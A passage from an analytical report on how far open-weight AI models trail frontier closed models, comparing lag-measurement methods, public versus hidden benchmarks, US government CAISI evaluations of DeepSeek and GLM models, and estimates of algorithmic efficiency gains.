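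The best follower's lag thus rises by one day every day, then drops when a better follower appears. A daily average such as Epoch AI's includes this waiting time, while a list of lags at release leaves it out. If followers are always four months behind at release, and a better one arrives every three months, the lag climbs from four months to seven before each new release, and the daily average is 5.5 months. Waiting time may help explain why Epoch AI's strict average was six months even though Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. If no better open-weight model appeared by 28 May, the last day of the study, Kimi K2.6's strict lag would have grown to more than six months.

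Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and by 3 December Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 31 points. That release didn't change Kimi's lag by first crossing, which was still counted from Fable 5.1.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary even more. Its developer's benchmark results suggested that it was close to the level of Claude Fable 5 and only about 37 days behind. Raschka's estimate of 95 days matches K3 to a model older than Fable 5, and counts to the release of K3's weights instead of the day Moonshot AI first offered the model. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the lag at four months at least and guessed six, because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Nobody can recalculate his figure because it is a judgement, but he tried to account for practical usefulness, while the other two estimates rely on benchmarks.

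### Sixteen months or 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has the widest range of published lags. A 2024 Epoch AI report on open models, led by Ben Cottier, found that Llama took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to TIME. Raschka gives a lag of only 71 days for the same model.

Both figures are correct. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Meta released Llama on 23 July 2024, which is 497 days, or 16.3 months, later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, also found that Llama took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The ECI scores in Epoch AI's October 2025 table support matching Llama with GPT-4o. Llama scored 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4, while the older Claude 3 Opus scored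 126.8.

Epoch AI's 2024 figure is the time from a well-known model's release to the release of the first open model that equalled it. Raschka instead counts back from Llama's release to that of the first closed model as good as Llama. Llama was about two points better than GPT-4, a gain that had taken the leading developers more than a year. OpenAI reached that level with GPT-4o only ten weeks before Llama's release, so Raschka's method gives a very short lag.

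Epoch AI's October 2025 study gives two more answers. It counted ties as matches, so DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, before Llama was released. The study also rated Llama on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, so by that standard Llama had no lag for its first seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Cottier summed up the 2024 report by saying that the best open model was on par with closed models, "but with a lag of about one year." That figure is an average, and the lag varied widely between tests. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, it was six months on GPQA Diamond and 20 months on the knowledge test MMLU. Most of the apparent drop from one year to Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the change of method, since Raschka's figure for the best open model of 2024 is 71 days.

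### The same calculation with different tests

Even with an identical rule, the lag depends on the index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the first-crossing rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026. Of the 324 open-weight models on the list, 23 had beaten every open-weight model before them. The latest, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The longest lag was DeepSeek-V3's and the shortest was DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On the ECI, the same rule reverses their order:

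| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months, behind Claude 3 Opus | 3.4 months, behind o1-preview and o1-mini |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 months, behind GPT-5 |

Over those 16 months, DeepSeek caught up rapidly on the Intelligence Index but fell back on the ECI. This is partly because the version of the Intelligence Index used here consists of hard tests chosen to distinguish between 2026 models. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on these tests that their ranking is noisy, and the same may be true of models from 2024. The ECI is more reliable for those years because it also includes easier tests.

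The ECI figure for V4 Pro is also sensitive to small changes in score. The model scored only 0.3 points below GPT-5, and if it had scored one point higher, its lag would have been about five months. The Intelligence Index's figure of 2.2 months still looks too short, because five months is more than twice as long and the US government's testing centre put the model about eight months behind.

The average lag across tests can stay flat while the lags on individual tests rise and fall. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculated monthly lags on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average stayed just under five months for the whole period, even though the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two and most of the others grew moderately.

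Another method fits a trend line to each group of models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, applied it to METR's time horizons in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of about 4.4 months. Trend lines reduce the influence of any single release but add assumptions of their own. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months each time the open models' time horizon doubled, and open models would overtake closed ones within about 11 months. Because the lines are converging so quickly, the measured lag is valid only for the date of the fit.

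### The first follower or the tenth

These estimates all concern the best follower, usually the best open-weight one. The same arithmetic works for any group of developers. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* also applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the result is negative whenever OpenAI is behind. The lag of the fifth or tenth developer is more useful than that of the first for measuring how widely a capability has spread.

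The lag for matching GPT-5's level depends on which follower is counted. On Epoch AI's scores, the first follower reached it after 3.4 months and the fifth after 8.0. The tenth had not reached it by June 2026, when those scores end, so its lag must be at least ten months. Leaving that lag out would create the same bias as leaving out any other unmatched level.

The lag has shrunk by a smaller percentage for later followers than for the first. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the first follower's lag fell by about 70%, from 11.6 months to 3.4, while the seventh's fell by about 55%, from about 21 months to 9.4.

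The right choice depends on the decision. A security official needs the lag of the first open-weight follower, since one such release can end the adaptation buffer. A company worried about depending on a single supplier needs the second or third developer to arrive. A regulator planning how many firms to supervise needs to know about the tenth. The published figures answer these and other questions:

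| Method | Question | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing, at release (Raschka) | How long before the follower's release did a leader reach its level? | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| First crossing, today (Raschka) | How long ago did a leader reach the level of the best open-weight model? | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| First crossing on the Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | The same as at release, on harder and newer tests | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
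| Daily average, ties allowed (Epoch AI) | On a typical day, how long ago was the leader last no more than a statistical tie ahead? | 4 months, January to May 2026 |
| Daily average, strictly higher score (Epoch AI) | On a typical day, how long ago would the best open-weight model last have led? | 6 months, January to May 2026 |
| Average over levels, ties allowed (Epoch AI) | How long did open-weight models take to reach the levels they have reached? | 3.5 months, January 2023 to October 2025 |
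| Score gap divided by the frontier's yearly rise | How long does the frontier take to gain as many points as the follower is behind? | About 6 months for Kimi K2.6, April 2026 |
| Distance between trend lines (Mozilla) | How far apart are the two groups once single releases are smoothed out? | 4.4 months, September 2026 |
| Looking forward from a named model | How long did the first follower take to match it? | For GPT-5, 3.4 months for any developer and about 8 for an open-weight model |
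| Lag of a later follower | How long until several developers had the capability? | For GPT-5, 8.0 months for the fifth follower; at least 10 for the tenth |

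## Whether hidden tests show a larger gap than public ones

Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by more on hidden tests than on public ones. In one comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was about twice as long on the hidden ones. Hidden tests also tend to be newer and more difficult, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from secrecy.

### Seventeen benchmarks compared

In May 2026 the researchers who run WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, compared lags on nine public benchmarks and eight hidden ones. The public ones included MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The hidden ones included WeirdML itself, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

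The researchers marked thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the release of the first closed model to reach that score and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. For example, if OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model, the lag is 4.3 months. If the same pair of models crosses several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers count the pair once. This left about 110 crossings.

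They date each lag to the open-weight model's release. This makes recent lags comparable with older ones, but the figures cover only gaps that followers have already closed.

By May 2026, the lag was eight to ten months on hidden tests and four to six months on public ones. On both, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real. From July 2024 onwards, counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

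The researchers also sorted the benchmarks by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks were hidden. It is therefore unclear from these data whether open-weight models are weak at reasoning or only look weak because the tests are hidden.

### Biases in the comparison

Some of the older scores are unreliable. The researchers found that developers themselves had reported about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and most of those on MMLU. These tests mainly cover the early years, so they have little effect on the figures for 2026. The cleanest data come from six benchmarks, three public and three hidden, that a single organisation ran for every model.

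A bigger problem is that no benchmark has been run on every model. If an untested open-weight model would have crossed a threshold first, the recorded lag is too long. Claude Opus 4.7 judged how likely this was at each threshold and rejected the doubtful data points. The researchers then restored some of those, but removed none that it had accepted. They published the reasons, though someone else could reasonably have kept a different set. Hidden tests are more prone to missing results because only their owners can test more models.

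Owners of hidden tests often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. A hosting company may make small mistakes in how it runs a model, which lower the model's scores by an amount that is hard to notice. Closed models don't have this disadvantage because their developers run them.

Some closed developers may also have had an unfair advantage on the hidden tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests pass through a closed developer's servers whenever someone tests its models. If that access raised their scores, closed models crossed some thresholds earlier than they would have without it. Luck can have the same effect, because the first model to cross a threshold often had a lucky run, and closed developers get more chances at one when a benchmark includes more closed models.

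The hosting, access and luck problems would all make the lag on hidden tests look longer than it is. Nobody has measured by how much, so the true ratio between hidden and public lags could be well below two. But developers can also practise on problems like those in a hidden test without seeing the questions. The researchers suspect that makers of open-weight models do this too, which would make the lag look shorter.

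### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, avoided the hosting problem by running the models itself. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. DeepSeek had reported results about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI concluded that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

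The two parties had chosen different tests. A developer can report the benchmarks on which its model does best, whereas CAISI says it committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance. These are its results on eight of the nine:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school contest mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
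| PUMaC 2024 (the same) | Public | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (the same) | Public | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Hidden | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
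| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly hidden | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. This contrast proves less than it seems to, because the mathematics tests are saturated. Every model in the table scored at least 90% on them, so they couldn't have shown a large gap.

The two software tests make a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, scoring 81% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 78% on the hidden PortBench, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from 74% to 44%. Some closed models had similar drops. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, fell from 73% to 41%, and in later tests Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87% to 61%. V4 Pro's drop is therefore not enough to conclude that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public benchmark. Either closed developers also tune their models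 to SWE-Bench Verified, or PortBench requires skills that the older test doesn't measure.

The ninth benchmark, a set of hacking challenges, supports the second possibility. V4 Pro scored about 32% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. That gap is wider than on either hidden test, although CAISI has since described the benchmark as public.

### How CAISI turns passes and failures into months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model completes the task is

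p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

This is the Epoch Capabilities Index's curve without the slope, so an extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount on every task. For V4 Pro's assessment, a program fitted capabilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older than the nine in the new tests.

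CAISI reports capability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 200 points roughly triple the odds and 400 points multiply them by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro mean that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of completing any given task:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
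|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

As on the Epoch index, the same difference in capability matters far more on hard tasks. This is another reason to expect a small gap on saturated public tests, even if no one has trained on the questions.

CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models against their release dates and found a gap of about eight months. This result depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. Each of the five subjects counted equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine. If it was also the only one among the 16, it had a fifth of the total weight. PortBench had at most a tenth, so the hidden tests together had up to 30%.

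yaroslavvb's count, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of the time, put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. But the Epoch Capabilities Index agrees with CAISI that the model was about level with GPT-5, and it uses a different and larger set of benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that CAISI's figure is just a product of two secret tests.

CAISI's data could also shorten the lag in the 17-benchmark study, which had no ARC-AGI-2 score for V4 Pro. A reader calculated that, by the study's method, a score of 46% would give a lag of about five months at the highest thresholds and eight or nine months at lower ones. The researchers agreed and said they would probably accept most of the new points.

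### GLM-5.2, and what CAISI hasn't tested

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. On yaroslavvb's count, the lag was 3.4 months. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most about two months behind. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6's 60%.

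The drop from eight months to six between the two assessments is weak evidence of catching up. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and GLM-5.2 did no better, with margins of error of about five points on both scores. On most of the other tests outside cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was only one or two points ahead. CAISI had also changed its benchmarks. The 15 it used in July omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results, and include a new test of hacking skill.

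An overall result for Moonshot AI's newest models would be more useful, because these have the shortest lags on other indexes. CAISI doesn't appear to have published one for Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro by early December. It did evaluate the company's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. In July, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, but it covers only cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a large gap in those capabilities.

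### The case against CAISI

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. Its announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He also called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". When the Secretary talks about its findings this way, CAISI would find it awkward to announce that a Chinese model had caught up with American ones.

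Outsiders also can't repeat the tests that matter most. CAISI hasn't published PortBench's tasks, and in May it described the benchmark in one sentence and promised more detail later. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tasks favour American models, as they might if CAISI tried them on American models while writing them. Publishing the tasks would allow that check, but developers could then train on them, which would ruin the test.

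CAISI also compared costs. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. For V4 Pro, it first excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule removes every comparison in which V4 Pro would look very cheap, including any with an equally capable but more expensive American model. CAISI could reasonably reply that a buyer looking for value should compare V4 Pro with the cheapest good alternative. Even against GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI used for costs.

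That last result and CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2 are hard to explain if CAISI was simply looking for bad news about China. Its technical work also looks careful. It ran both models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that nothing was wrong. The political objection is still a good reason to want a second opinion on the eight-month gap for V4 Pro, and Epoch AI's estimate agrees with it. For GLM-5.2, the index that yaroslavvb used gives a gap little more than half as long as CAISI's six months.

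### Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index

That index has since shifted toward private tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in September, it added "more private test sets to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, which leading models had saturated. Later that month, version 4.3 raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, according to a company post archived by The Code. Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 5, released on 27 October, as the first to rely mostly on private data. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* gives the share as 60%.

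The weights come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of files | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office routines in simulated business software | 5% | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software, good enough to accept | 15% | Apparently |
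| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a command line | 10% | Apparently not |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at a command line | 15% | Apparently not |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | Apparently |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for made-up answers | 15% | Apparently |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard questions in many subjects | 10% | No |

The entries marked "apparently" are inferences, but they fit ITHome's figure, since the five tests classed as private have a combined weight of 60%.

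According to ITHome, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, had just reported that Kimi was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the old version. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

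ITHome attributes the gap to private questions, which it says removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones. Its own breakdown of the scores only partly supports this. Kimi trailed most clearly on HLE-Diamond, where it scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34% to the 63% of the leader, GPT-6 Astra. HLE-Diamond isn't private, and Terminal-Bench-Science doesn't seem to be either. HLE-Diamond alone accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between Kimi and Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science could account for up to 4.4 more, since Opus 5.5 scored no higher than the leader. More than half of the gap may therefore come from these two tests.

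On FrontierCode, which seems to be private, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi scored 28% and 25.5%, about the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 25.7% at its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 led that test. Kimi also came first outright on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. The gap seems to vary more by subject than by whether the questions are secret or published.

In the same release, Artificial Analysis also removed four tests, introduced harder versions of others and changed the weights, so the gap's growth from 3 points to 12 doesn't isolate the effect of keeping tests secret. The gap also depends on the effort setting. Opus 5.5's score varies by 23 points between its lowest and highest effort levels, so at the lowest it would score well below Kimi.

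Artificial Analysis's marking could slightly favour the closed leaders. AA-Briefcase has one of the largest weights, and models do much of its marking, including choosing the better of two pieces of work. The company's documentation lists judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and says that using three reduces bias towards any one family of models, but the panel includes no open-weight model. If judges favour work that resembles their own, all three companies' models would have an advantage over everyone else's.

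The shortest recent lag also comes from Artificial Analysis, so an evaluator's preference for hidden tests doesn't always produce a long one. Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from the company's Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind in December. (The deficit may be out of date, since PYMNTS had already reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is 19 points above Kimi's October result.)

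### Why the gap might be larger on hidden tests

Faulty hosting is the easiest explanation to check, and CAISI's work mostly rules it out for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It could still account for part of the longer lag in the 17-benchmark study. It might also have a small effect on CAISI's results, because CAISI reproduced scores on short science and mathematics questions, which would not reveal a fault that appears only after hours of work with software tools.

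Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, ended up in the training data, so the model can give the right answer from memory. Contamination is plausible for any test whose questions have been online for a year or more, such as the mathematics contests, and it can happen by accident if a developer doesn't filter its data well. However, it can't explain the several poor results that open-weight models have had on public tests.

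A developer can also train its model to do well on a type of test without using the actual questions. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 provides a small piece of evidence for this. Z AI supplied a prompt that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a percentage for its confidence. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. The wording is identical to the standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known public benchmark, as it appears in the Artificial Analysis documentation. School mathematics problems don't need that format, so the prompt most likely helps because the model had practised a great deal in the style of that benchmark. Closed developers may do the same, but nobody has published an equivalent check on their models.

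The last explanation is that followers train on a narrower range of material. The 17-benchmark study suggests that large closed developers have more varied data, more business customers and more feedback from real use. A model with narrower training could legitimately do well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on unfamiliar ones. This would fit the results on both public and hidden tests, including Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its poor score on the science version. It would also fit GPT-5.4 mini's fall on PortBench, if small models learn less from broad training than large ones do.

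Narrow training probably explains more of the gap than contamination, though none of these studies can prove it, because none compares published and secret questions from the same test. The cause matters to anyone choosing a model, because hidden tests would give roughly the right lag if the main problem were contamination inflating public scores, but may still understate it if followers' training is too narrow. Even a secret benchmark consists of well-defined tasks that can be marked. The researchers suspect that the gap in everyday work is larger than the one they measured, but they call this speculation.

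## What lets followers catch up, and how much they depend on the leaders

A follower rarely needs as much compute as the leader used, because training methods, data and chips keep improving. It can also save effort by copying the leaders' methods, hiring their staff or training on their models' outputs. Nobody knows exactly how much each of these contributes, but the answer determines whether the leaders could slow the spread of a capability by sharing less.

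### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how falling training costs affect large and small developers. In 2017, training a program to classify photographs from the standard ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" writes a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute. Better chips improve f_h, which converts money into operations, and better algorithms improve f_a, which converts operations into performance. As either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

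In their example, a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has a much better model, as in Amodei's argument about DeepSeek. If everyone has the same methods, budgets alone determine when each of them reaches the capability.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer produces a noticeably better program. The advantage grows if the leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their best methods private, and Pilz and colleagues thought the leaders were doing both.

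### A formula for the lag

Suppose a leader trains a model with a certain amount of compute, and the compute needed for that level of capability then falls by a factor of g each year. A follower can afford only 1/k of what the leader used. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of gᵗ, so the follower can match the model once gᵗ = k. This gives

lag in years = ln k / ln g

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Extra lag with a twentieth |
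|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 8 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 5 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2 months |

In the formula, the lag is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute takes only twice as long to catch up as one with a tenth.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and g is 3, Moonshot should have needed 27 months to match GPT-5 with the compute it used for K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after 8.4 months. Epoch AI's data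 give no compute estimate for K2.6. If it took the same amount as K2.5, g is about 32. If it took twice as much, g is about 12.

One possible explanation is that Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute is too high. If OpenAI used only a third of that amount, g falls from 32 to about 7. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to public tests, so that its score overstates its capability. Followers may also be able to save compute in ways that the leader couldn't, such as distillation. If this cuts the follower's requirement by a further factor of d, the lag becomes ln(k/d) / ln g. With g at 6, a d of about 3 would fully explain the 8.4 months. With g at 3, d would have to be about 5.

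The formula is unreliable when two developers have been working in parallel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 have almost identical ECI scores and came out 93 days apart. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic used about eight times as much compute, so the implied g is about 4,000. But DeepSeek had done most of its computation by December 2024, when it trained R1's base model, V3. It therefore already needed much less compute than Anthropic before Claude's release, at least for the skills in the index.

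### Why estimates of g disagree

The best-known estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months across models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Amodei's guess of about 4 and a figure of about 3 from *The Price of Progress*. The similarity of these figures is only limited support for the estimate, because the last one is based on the prices of running models, not the compute used to train them. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, so it omits the reasoning training that has driven much recent progress.

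Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical method behind the ECI and arrived at 6. They assumed that

capability = m × ln(training compute) + b

where m measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate m, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, since within each generation Meta had used the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

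This result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The estimate of g is 4 using only the Llama 2 generation and 20 using only Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the developers with the most efficient methods instead of those with the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

They also left out distilled models, because some of the compute behind them went into training their teachers. That makes sense for measuring how quickly the leaders' methods improve. But a follower doesn't have to train the teacher, so the lower compute requirement is the relevant one for catching up. Aaron Scher made this argument in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

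Scher measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell between 2023 and 2025. He used thresholds five points apart on the version of the index current at the time. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which thresholds were most reliable was 57, which he rounded to 60. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one was better and had used about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a decline of roughly a factor of 40 a year.

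The results for single thresholds ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so neither the average nor the median is precise. A commenter on the full post suspected that the average was high because of two models known for wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter conceded the point. The commenter still thought the method exaggerated progress, since newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and often use more compute when answering, but agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up. Scher's own overall estimate was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 2 and 200.

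He also predicted that by 29 September 2026, someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with about a twentieth of its training compute. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so checking the prediction would require rerunning the old ones.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and guesses that g is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It attributes much of the gain to better data, including text that developers generate with other models. It also reports a criticism of the 2024 study's assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, true growth could be up to nine times slower.

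| Source | What it measured | Estimate of g |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Developers with the most efficient methods | 9 |
| Epoch AI | A guess covering all training | 10 |
| Scher | Least compute to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) |

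Scher's figures suit the lag formula best because they measure the minimum compute anyone needed to repeat an earlier result. They include savings from distillation, so they can't show what would happen if followers lost access to the leaders' models.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

All of these estimates treat g as the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gains from better algorithms depend on how much compute a developer has. They took a small modern language model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

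Before 2017, most language models used a design called the LSTM. The Transformer has since replaced it, and its efficiency advantage grows with compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to typical 2023 compute budgets gives a factor in the hundreds. The researchers attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured in logarithms, to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Overall, they estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of 2.1 a year.

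One study concluded that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large compute budgets. But it had to extrapolate a long way, since the 2023 budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those of its largest LSTM experiments. It also didn't test better data or post-training, which may be where followers save the most.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 5, a developer needs 20 units of compute to reach a capability of 100. If A rises to 10, it needs only 10 units. Raising A further, even to 1,000, doesn't reduce the compute needed. A follower with less than 10 units could therefore never match a leader at 100, however long it waited for better algorithms.

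If Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are even roughly right, the record of catching up doesn't fit the extreme version of scale dependence. A weaker version could still be true. Moonshot and DeepSeek train at a large enough scale to get most of the Transformer's benefit, while a university with a thousandth of their compute may not. Scale dependence would then limit how many developers catch up more than it would delay the best-funded followers.

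It also makes a low g more plausible for the followers that are already close. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of steadily larger modern models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A company that already uses Transformers already has the gain from switching to them, so it needs new savings to match GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute. These savings probably come mostly from better data and from what the leaders have shown to work.

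### Published methods and people who change jobs

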